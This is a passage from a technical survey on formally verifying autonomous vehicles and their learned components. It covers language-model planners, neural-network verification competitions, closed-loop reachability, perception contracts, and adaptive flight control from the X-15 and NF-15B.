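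The proof for two obstacles therefore provides no evidence about three, so the limits must come from the mission's operating domain. The model must also resemble the real flight. If each move in the wind uses 1.1 units of battery, a flight with two obstacles uses 30.8 units and fails. A model with large steps can let a drone pass through a thin wall unless it checks the space between consecutive positions.

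Solving such problems faster would not make the model more accurate. One way to address inaccuracy is to connect the model closely to the machine. *A Bigraph-Based Digital Twin for Multi-UAV Landing Management* (2026) describes a model-checked system that assigns landing pads to several drones and avoids conflicts between them. The system links the model to real Crazyflies, which are small research drones, and keeps the two synchronised during operation. This can reveal where the drones' behaviour differs from the model, but only in situations that actually occur.

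### Planners based on language models

A planner built on a large language model has no list of rules or plans for a checker to explore. Its decisions come from billions of numbers and depend on the exact wording of its input. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) therefore treats the model as a black box. The researchers describe the current state in words, ask the model for an action, add every state that action could lead to, and repeat this for each new state. The probabilistic checker Storm then analyses the result.

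In one of their tests, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 4 × 4 squares with four holes. The ice is so slippery that the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The researchers compared several language models with a small neural network trained by trial and error on the task:

| Decision-maker | Chance of falling in | States reached | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
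| Trained network | 0.18 | 14 | under 1 s |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.97 | 17 | 13 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion) | 0.98 | 17 | 4 h 15 min |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0 | 4 | 0.5 s |

Mistral's perfect safety record is misleading because its agent can reach only four squares. The agent satisfies the safety property by barely moving, and it never reaches the goal, which is at least six moves from the start.

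These were small models, much weaker than those available in late 2026, so their poor results are little evidence of how a current planner would perform. The method's running time is a more lasting problem. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state, and its check on a simple stock-trading task had not finished after five hours. Even at one second per answer, checking a planner with a million reachable states would take 11.6 days.

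The method also requires the model to be *memoryless*, meaning its action depends only on the current state. Most language-model planners also receive a history of earlier observations and actions, so each different history counts as a separate state. If each step has ten possible observations, there are 10²⁰ histories after 20 steps.

Gross and colleagues also had to fix the random seed so that the same question always got the same answer. Their result applies only to one model with one seed, one wording of the question and one program for reading the answer. Changing any of these can change the agent's decisions, so it would require a new check.

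Checking a plan is often easier than checking the planner. A written plan is a finite list of steps, and an ordinary model checker can search it for violations before the robot carries it out. This check has to run during the mission, so it needs a deadline and a safe action, such as landing, in case the plan fails or the check takes too long. If the language model chooses one action at a time without writing a plan, a monitor has to check each action as it comes.

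## What can be proved about a trained neural network and the vehicle it steers?

A neural network that steers a vehicle takes continuous inputs such as distance and speed, so even a small network has far too many possible inputs for a model checker to examine one by one. But a trained network is a fixed formula, so a verification tool can work out what that formula does to a whole range of inputs at once.

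Some researchers prove properties of the network alone, and their tools can now handle certain networks with more than a hundred million adjustable values (parameters). Others try to prove that the closed loop of network and vehicle is safe, which is what matters on the road, but their networks have at most about a thousand neurons. Both kinds of proof hold for one fixed set of parameters, so they no longer apply if the network keeps learning in service.

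### Bounding a network's output

An *input-output property* requires every input in a region X to produce an output in a region Y. For example, the brake command must be at least 0.6 whenever an obstacle is 10 to 20 m ahead and the speed is 5 to 10 m/s. For image classifiers, the usual property is *local robustness*, which requires the label of a particular photograph to stay the same if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount ε. A verification tool searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It proves the property if it can show that no counterexample exists.

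Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an *activation function*. A common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without activation functions, the network would be a single linear formula, and its largest value would be easy to find.

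Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 1. *Bound propagation* passes ranges through the network layer by layer. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the output of the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second, which gives y ≤ 2. This bound is sound but too high to prove the requirement, because the ranges don't record that the two ReLUs can't both be positive.

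*Branch-and-bound* splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover all inputs, so y is always at most 1.

Better tools also keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) describes a common way to do this. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, with d = x₁ − x₂, the first ReLU is at most (d + 1)/2 and the second at most (−d + 1)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the tool proves the property without splitting.

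Often it still has to split. Suppose a network limits a steering command to 0.5 by computing

y = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.5), with d between −1 and 1.

The first ReLU is at most (d + 1)/2. The second is subtracted, so the tool needs a lower bound for it, and any line α(d − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 is a valid one. The best choice, α = ½, gives y ≤ 0.75, which is still too high. After the tool splits the range of d at 0, y is at most 0 on the negative side. On the positive side, the first ReLU equals d, and α = 1 gives y ≤ 0.5, the true maximum.

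### Why some proofs take so long

Each ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative may force the verifier to split the problem into two cases, so n such ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds avoid most of the splits in practice, but no known method avoids them for every network.

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification tool for ReLU networks, proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. This is because a network can encode the problem of deciding whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the statement "a or b or not c" is false,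 and 0 otherwise. With one ReLU per statement, plus a few to rule out values between 0 and 1, the network can reach a certain output exactly when all the statements can be true together.

The Reluplex team tested its tool on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype of the system used 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the encounter between two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times the size of those earlier tools could handle. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes this partly to "lazy" splitting, in which the tool splits a ReLU only when it has to.

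Researchers still use these networks as a benchmark. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

### The state of the art for networks alone

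Those results come from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 main benchmarks for the previous year.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, and improves the bounds' slopes, α, step by step. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, or 94%. Almost a third of these problems concern tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and without them the share is 91%. A deliberately simple tool that uses linear bounds without branch-and-bound solved 46%.

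The results vary widely between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG16 (photo classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photo classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 62% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. Some of the VGG16 problems also allow only a single pixel to change, so the inputs to most neurons stay on one side of zero. The ReluSplitter benchmark confirms that undecided neurons cause much of the work. It rewrites a network to have more of them while computing exactly the same function, and the same property becomes harder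 to prove.

A problem also counts as solved when the tool finds a counterexample. For the traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples in all 36 solved problems, and no tool proved any of the 45 properties.

The proved properties are often narrow. MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor scenes, tests whether a classifier's output stays the same when a robot's camera moves slightly. The best tools solved 99 of 100 problems and proved 93 properties. But the movements are on the order of 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving robot.

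Special training can make it possible to prove properties over a wider range of inputs, but it makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, the networks classified 84–85% of the unchanged test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer robust for 60–66%. At 8/255, the figures dropped to about 57% and 35%. The tool ran out of time on up to 14% of the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

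### When the verifier is wrong

Verification tools can have bugs themselves, and several gave wrong answers in the competition. One produced 955 incorrect results, mostly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This could be a real advance, but ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. The benchmark's designers had also removed nearly all transformer problems with known counterexamples, so an unsound tool could get a perfect score.

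The runner-up's developers had the coding assistant Claude Code write their tool, Vibecheck, over two months. It solved 3,108 problems with no incorrect results, close behind a tool that specialists have refined for years. A good record doesn't prove that Vibecheck, or any other tool, is sound. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

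Rounding causes subtler disagreements. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result, so the order of additions can change the answer. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum has too many digits to store. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount. This slightly enlarged the region X, and the larger region may contain a counterexample when the original has none. One tool could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within X, and a fixed reference program runs the network on it. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result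 no longer counts against another tool's proof.

A proof about the network's exact formula doesn't automatically apply to the program in the vehicle, because the program rounds numbers. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter property, such as y ≤ 0.99 when they need y ≤ 1, if they know how large the rounding errors can get.

### Adding the vehicle

Safety is a property of the closed loop formed by the network and the vehicle, because the network may correct a bad output at the next step, and a series of individually acceptable outputs can still lead to a crash. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) cites a 2022 closed-loop study of ACAS Xu whose title includes the claim that the compressed early prototype "is unsafe".

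To verify a closed loop, a tool computes reachable sets by alternating between the network and the vehicle:

1. Start with the set of all states the vehicle might be in.
2. Bound the commands the network can give in those states.
3. Use the vehicle's equations of motion to bound where those commands can take it in one control period.
4. Check that the result doesn't touch the unsafe region, then repeat from step 2.

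Every round adds some over-approximation, and the next round starts from the enlarged set, so the error can grow quickly. The drifting vehicle from the discussion of late answers is an example. Its distance from the path follows x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k), and its controller sets u = −0.9x. If x starts between −1 and 1, then 1.2x lies within ±1.2 and u within ±0.9. Adding these ranges gives ±2.1. After five jobs the computed range is ±41, although the true one is ±0.0024.

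The remedy is again to keep track of how the command depends on the state. Suppose a network has learned this controller, and the tool can show that u = −0.9x ± 0.05. The next state is then 0.3x ± 0.05, and the computed range settles at about ±0.07. But a straight line fits a network less closely over a wider range of states. If the error is 0.8 times the half-width of the current range, each step multiplies the half-width by 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and the computed range grows without limit. Tools therefore often split the starting set into small pieces and follow each one separately.

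A tool can sometimes avoid the repeated rounds by examining a single step. This requires a function V of the state, such as V = |x|, that gets smaller at every step throughout a region. The vehicle can then never leave the set of states in that region where V is below a given value, however long it drives. In the example, |0.3x| is smaller than |x| unless x is zero. The decrease in V is an input-output property, so tools that handle only networks can prove it. In Ladner and colleagues' competition, two tools solved all 80 problems in a benchmark of this kind for a drone that moves in two dimensions. But the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them, and somebody first has to find a suitable V.

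### What closed-loop tools can prove

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted twelve closed-loop benchmarks on the same computer. No controller in the benchmarks has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs.

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car travels at about 30 m/s when another car 79 to 100 m ahead suddenly starts to brake. The network adjusts the following car's acceleration every 0.1 s. For the next 5 s, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 s. At 30 m/s this is about 52 m, so the requirement is much stricter than avoiding a collision. All four tools proved that the gap stays above this limit.

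| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s | violated |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s | proved, 33 s |
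| Quadrotor altitude | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | not proved | – |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | – | not proved | – |

(\* With continuous feedback, explained below. A dash means no reported result.)

Splitting the starting set can take a lot of computation. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach completed a proof only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions. Training can make verification much faster. CORA verified the robust navigation network, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single ones, about 180 times faster than the ordinary version.

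In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must stay under a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Nobody has yet proved that it does. Simulations look safe, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the unusual form of the speed limit. The starting set probably contributes too. At the corner nearest the target, the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s when the limit is 0.403 m/s, which leaves almost no room for over-approximation. With the range of starting speeds halved, JuliaReach proved the property in 7 seconds.

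### VerticalCAS

The VerticalCAS benchmark belongs to the same family of collision-avoidance systems as ACAS Xu. Other researchers have studied this family with a hybrid-systems proof. Every second, one of nine small networks chooses an advisory for the pilot, such as "do not climb". The previous advisory determines which network runs.

In the test, another aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards its altitude. The vertical gap must be more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. The pilot can respond to many of the advisories with any of three accelerations, which allows up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of responses. The tools didn't cover them all. Instead, they assumed that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always the one that takes the aircraft closer to the other:

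| Descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same eight results and took less than 0.4 s for each. JuliaReach covered only the middle acceleration, gave the same four results and took at most 0.02 s. The "proved" in the last column still doesn't cover every pilot, because a different response now can change the next advisory, so the worst choice at each second may not produce the worst sequence.

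At least some of the violations were unavoidable under any advisory. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². If an aircraft is 129 feet above the other and descending at 25.5 ft/s, accelerating upward at that rate leaves a gap of 129 − 25.5 + 5.4 = 108.9 feet after one second. Its descent has then slowed to 14.8 ft/s, so the gap after two seconds is 108.9 − 14.8 + 5.4 = 99.5 feet, which is below the required 100. A violation also isn't yet a near collision, because the two aircraft stay at least 15 seconds apart horizontally throughout the test. The specification is impossible to meet in some cases and stricter than safety requires, which is a failure of validation.

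### Proofs that assume an instant answer

Three of the four tools model a controller that reads the state once per control period and holds its command until the next reading. immrax instead models continuous feedback, as if the network recalculated its command at every instant.

Replacing periodic commands with continuous feedback changes the system being verified and can change the result. In the pendulum example, the pendulum must be within a certain range of angles from 0.5 s to 1 s after the start. The controller meets this requirement when it issues a new command every 0.05 s. With continuous feedback, immrax found a starting point from which the pendulum reaches that range too late. Updating commands more often therefore doesn't necessarily make a controller safer, and a proof for one control period doesn't carry over to another.

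None of the twelve benchmarks includes computation delay in its equations. The description of one, a pole balanced on a cart, mentions a controller "latency" of 0.02 s, but this appears to be the control period. All the proofs therefore assume that a command takes effect the moment the sensors read the state.

That assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose the drifting vehicle's network needs one full period to compute its answer, so each command is based on the previous state:

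x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) − 0.9·x(k−1).

Without the delay, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.3, 0.09 and 0.03. With the delay, and with no command in progress at the start, the error goes to 1.2, 0.54, −0.43 and −1.00. The vehicle swings from side to side, and the swings shrink by only about 5% per job. Every command is on time in the sense that it arrives within its period, but a proof that ignores the delay describes a vehicle that steers much better than the real one.

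Engineers can include a fixed delay by treating the previous command as part of the vehicle's state. This adds dimensions for the tool to handle, and engineers still need a bound on the network's response time.

### Nobody can specify a pedestrian

The controllers in these benchmarks receive exact numbers for position and speed, but a real vehicle often has to work them out from camera images. The method has a more basic problem with images. To prove that a network detects pedestrians, engineers would need the property "for every image that contains a pedestrian, the network reports one". The region X would be the set of all such images, and nobody can write down which images belong to it, which is largely why engineers train a network for the task.

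*Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) lists this lack of specifications among the main obstacles to safety guarantees, along with the size of the networks and their sensitivity to small changes. Local robustness can't replace the missing specifications, because it shows only that the network gives the same answer for near-copies of one labelled photograph. A pedestrian who takes a single step changes many pixels by far more than 1/255.

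One way to describe the possible camera images is to train a second network that generates them from the vehicle's position and a few numbers representing lighting and surroundings. Researchers then join this network to the controller, so the combined network has only a handful of inputs. It has four in a benchmark from Ladner and colleagues' competition in which an aircraft steers along a taxiway, and several tools solved all 60 problems. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) extends the idea to the closed loop by bounding the possible images, then the commands and then the next states. But such a proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it doesn't apply to low sun on a wet surface if the network never learned to generate those conditions.

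Pasareanu replaces the perception network with a much simpler model, either worst-case or probabilistic, so that an ordinary model checker can analyse the whole system. For a probabilistic model, engineers can measure how often the network makes each kind of mistake. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car stops in time if the detector spots the pedestrian in any one of five frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of failure is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

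Assuming independence is risky, though. Suppose instead that the detector misses the same one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame, perhaps because of dark clothing at night, and misses the others in about 9% of frames. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the chance of failure is now at least 1%, a thousand times higher. A model with the right average miss rate can therefore be badly wrong about the chance of failure. The rates themselves also hold only for conditions like those in the test data.

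The other approach starts from what the vehicle needs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that a *perception contract* is a simplified description of the perception network that must satisfy two conditions. It must include every output the real network might produce, at least in some stated part of the operating domain, and the vehicle must stay safe given any output the description includes.

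For example, suppose the drifting vehicle must stay within 0.5 m of its path, and its camera estimates x with an error e. The controller gives u = −0.9(x + e), and the next state is 0.3x − 0.9e. If |x| is at most 0.5, the next distance is at most 0.15 + 0.9|e|, which stays below 0.5 as long as |e| is no more than 0.38 m. The engineers can thus use the vehicle's safety requirement to specify what the camera network must do, without referring to pixels. Pasareanu suggests that specifications derived this way can also serve as monitors on the network's outputs during operation.

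This turns most of the problem into ordinary mathematics, but it must still be shown empirically that the real network keeps its error below 0.38 m on every image it will meet, and the set of those images is as hard to specify as before. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* validates this condition with recorded inputs and outputs because the perception software and its dependence on the environment are too complex for a proof. At ten frames a second, a network that exceeds the limit in one frame in 10,000 does so about every 17 minutes. A single 1 m error is enough to push the example vehicle from the centre of its path to 0.9 m off it.

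## What changes when the component keeps learning during the mission?

A proof about a neural network covers one fixed set of parameters. If the parameters are frozen, the proof still holds during the mission, but the network can meet conditions that were missing from its training data, such as snow, and the assumptions about its inputs may then be false. If engineers retrain the network between missions, the parameters change, but there is some time to check the new ones. An *adaptive component* changes its parameters while the vehicle is moving, so its next command may come from parameters that nobody has checked.

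Learning can make a stable system unstable by changing one parameter. For the drifting vehicle, x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k), the controller sets u = −w·x with w = 0.9. With a delay of one period, the vehicle's swings shrink by about 5% per job. Suppose learning raises w to 1.05. Without the delay, this is an improvement, because each job cuts the error to 0.15 times its previous size instead of 0.3 times. With the delay, the swings grow by about 2.5% per job, which testing at w = 0.9 would not reveal.

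Learning also takes computing time. To learn from an example, a network has to calculate its answer, work backward through its layers to find how each parameter affected the error, and adjust the parameters. Working backward takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as calculating the answer, so a network that answers in 20 ms may need 60 ms to answer and learn. Engineers can bound the time for one learning step or run the step on a separate processor, but they usually can't bound the number of steps the network needs to reach good parameters, because that depends on what the vehicle encounters. For example, a car that drives straight for an hour learns little about steering through bends.

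### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that flew as high as 108 km. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a strong effect lower down. The controller therefore needed a high *gain* (a large movement of the surfaces for a given error) at high altitude and a low one during the descent. One of the three aircraft had a system that adjusted its own gains without a neural network. It had only three gains to adjust, one each for pitch, roll and yaw.

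NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system adjusted its own gain in flight. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation below a set size. This worked well on most of its 65 flights, and engineers considered it better than a fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere. But other signals could interfere with the measurement of the oscillation. Electrical noise lowered the gain at the wrong time, and a large command could overload the electronics and mask the oscillation, so that the gain rose too far. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch control was using all the available movement of the tail surfaces that also controlled roll.

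On November 15, 1967, the system contributed to a fatal accident. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs it second by second. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported malfunction lights. Ground controllers kept telling him that the flight looked good, the last time 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

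The aircraft came out of the spin in a steep, upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

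Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance set off the accident and that the adaptive system's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared. Adams could probably also have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the adaptive system after switching to manual control, as the procedure required. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near its maximum gain.

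### What a Lyapunov proof covers

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) describes how hard lessons about the trade-off between stability and performance led researchers toward adaptive controllers with stability proofs. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the anomalous behaviour from the X-15-3 accident in simulation and used such methods to design a "provably correct" controller for the aircraft.

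Like some closed-loop proofs for fixed networks, these rely on a function V that never increases, which engineers call a *Lyapunov function*. For an adaptive controller, V includes the error in the parameters as well as the error in the vehicle's position. Suppose a vehicle's distance x from its path changes at the rate ẋ = ax + u, and nobody knows a. The controller sets u = −kx and learns by raising k at the rate k̇ = γx², where γ is the learning rate. Let k\* = a + 1, a gain that would bring the vehicle back to its path, and define

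V = x²/2 + (k − k\*)²/2γ.

Its rate of change is

V̇ = x(ax − kx) + (k − k\*)x² = (a − k\*)x² = −x².

V therefore never rises, so x and k stay bounded, and x tends to zero. This happens even though the controller never determines the value of a.

The proof also gives numerical bounds. If x starts at 1, k starts 3 below k\*, and γ = 10, then V starts at 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. The vehicle can never be more than √(2 × 0.95) = 1.38 from its path, and it spends at most 0.95/0.5² = 3.8 s in total at distances above 0.5. Faster learning is safer in theory, since lowering γ to 1 raises the distance bound to 3.16.

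A real vehicle may become unstable under this rule, because the model leaves out sensor noise, delay and limits on the size of a command. The rule lets k rise but never fall. If noise makes the measured x fluctuate by 0.1 around zero, k rises by about 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 per second, even when the vehicle is exactly on its path. In the model, this rise does no harm. But if commands take effect 50 ms late and a is about 1, the vehicle becomes unstable once k exceeds about 31. Starting from 2, k would reach that limit in about five minutes.

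Designers can add a *dead zone*, which stops the controller from learning from small errors, or *weight decay*, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero. They can also set hard limits on the parameters. With such changes, the proof usually no longer shows that the error tends to zero, only that it stays within some bound.

### A neural network on an F-15

In 2006, NASA began flight-testing a neural network meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. The network, installed on a heavily modified F-15, was little more than a weighted sum of its inputs. It updated its weights every 12.5 ms and added its output to the commands of a conventional controller. A Lyapunov proof showed that the design's errors and weights stay bounded, and the engineers added dead zones and weight limits.

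They simulated one kind of damage by changing how the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow. This made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how close it came to instability. In the most severe case flown both with and without learning, the margins work out as follows:

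| Change that would cause instability | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the controller's gain | 18% | 44% |
| Extra delay | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |

In the mildest case, however, learning reduced the tolerable delay slightly, from 0.24 to 0.21 s.

The weights also kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre. One reached its limit, and the gain rose further. Bosworth warns that this could eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate. The network had no measurement of its stability margin, so it could react only after an oscillation had begun. Bosworth could calculate the margins only by treating the weights as constant at their average over the manoeuvre.

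The other simulated failure was a jammed left stabilator, half of the horizontal tail. Pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement in the ratings with the network. The pilots were learning too, which made the network's effect harder to judge. Without the network, one pilot rated precise formation flying with the failure at 5 on the first attempt and 3 on a later date.

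The other pilot rated roll control 7 in two of three tests with the network on, because the pilot's own corrections made the aircraft rock. A weight that fed roll motion into pitch control had grown. A change in a second weight could have cancelled the effect, but the dead zone, which was meant to keep the network from learning from noise, filtered out every error that might have caused that change. The network therefore did not correct the oscillation.

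In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues identify delay as another cause. Data took four to five cycles, or 50 to 63 ms, to pass between the network and the flight computer. After each command from the pilot, the delay produced an error that no learning could remove. The network responded by increasing a weight, which raised the gain and led to oscillations. The oscillations produced larger errors and further learning. This does not contradict the Lyapunov proof, because an oscillation can stay bounded and still make an aircraft hard to fly.

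The team then changed the network's inputs, simplified the dead zones, added weight decay and slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres. With the tail jammed, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without a network, 5 with the original network and 3 with the new one. In a rolling manoeuvre, the new network cut the largest error in roll rate from about 14 to 7 degrees per second. The ratings come from very few flights, so the error measurements are stronger evidence.

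The network ran on a single computer with no backup, and a fault could have sent the control surfaces to their limits. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the safeguards in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. A monitor switched back to conventional control if the aircraft left a preset range of speeds, angles and accelerations. In a simulated runaway pitch command, the monitor switched at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

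The engineers therefore added a limiter that kept the network's command inside a slowly moving window, within which it could change quickly. If the command stayed at the edge of the window, learning stopped, and the network disconnected after 0.1 to 0.25 s. The limiter reduced the peak to about 2.3 g. According to a summary by Bosworth, the only safety disconnections in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

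### Approving a range of parameters in advance

The F-15's weight limits kept the weights from growing without end, but nobody had proved that every combination of weights within those limits was safe. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for limits that come with such a proof. They start from a network that meets its requirement and search for the largest region of parameter values that all meet it too. In the simplest version, the region is a box, so each parameter can move up or down by its own fixed amount. The proof passes ranges of values through the network, as other verification tools do, but it treats the weights as ranges too. If a later update would take the parameters outside the box, the software moves them to the nearest point inside.

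This amounts to approving a range of updates in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that regulators might accept it as safety evidence. Enforcing a box takes very little time, since the software only has to clip each parameter to its allowed range. But their requirement concerns average performance over a set of data, and an average can hide failures in rare situations. They also estimate that average from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. Their tests used image and text classifiers, not vehicles.

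Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the idea to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers first list every dangerous action in every state. The method then finds a box of parameters within which the agent never prefers a dangerous action. In one test, an agent that had learned to cross a grid of 4 × 4 squares without falling into holes had to learn a new layout. Afterward, the researchers tested it on both:

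| Method of retraining | Dangerous states handled safely, old layout | Safe runs, old layout | Goal reached, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Parameters confined to the box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee covers only the old layout, so the agent could still fall into a new hole. It also requires a finite list of states. The box may not contain any parameters that work well on the new task. On an 8 × 8 grid, performance on the new layout dropped a little.

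Switching between parameter values while the vehicle is moving may be unsafe even if every value in the box is safe when it stays fixed. For the drifting vehicle with its one-period delay, errors eventually shrink by about 2.5% per job with w fixed at 0.95, and by about 7% with w fixed at 0.25. But if w repeats the sequence 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.25, errors grow by about 4.5% every four jobs.

Engineers therefore need a proof that also covers the changes, such as a single function V that shrinks whichever value w takes next. Without the delay, V = |x| works for any w between 0.4 and 2, because each job shrinks the error by at least 20%. SafeAdapt avoids the problem by defining safety as a property of each action.

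### Restricting actions instead of parameters

A *shield* restricts the agent's actions without changing how it learns. Suppose the drifting vehicle must stay within 1.5 of its path. At each job, the shield permits only commands that keep |1.2x + u| at or below 1.5. At x = 1.4, the command must be −0.18 or lower, so if the network outputs −0.1, the shield sends −0.18 instead. The vehicle then stays within its limit even if the network has learned to output bad commands.

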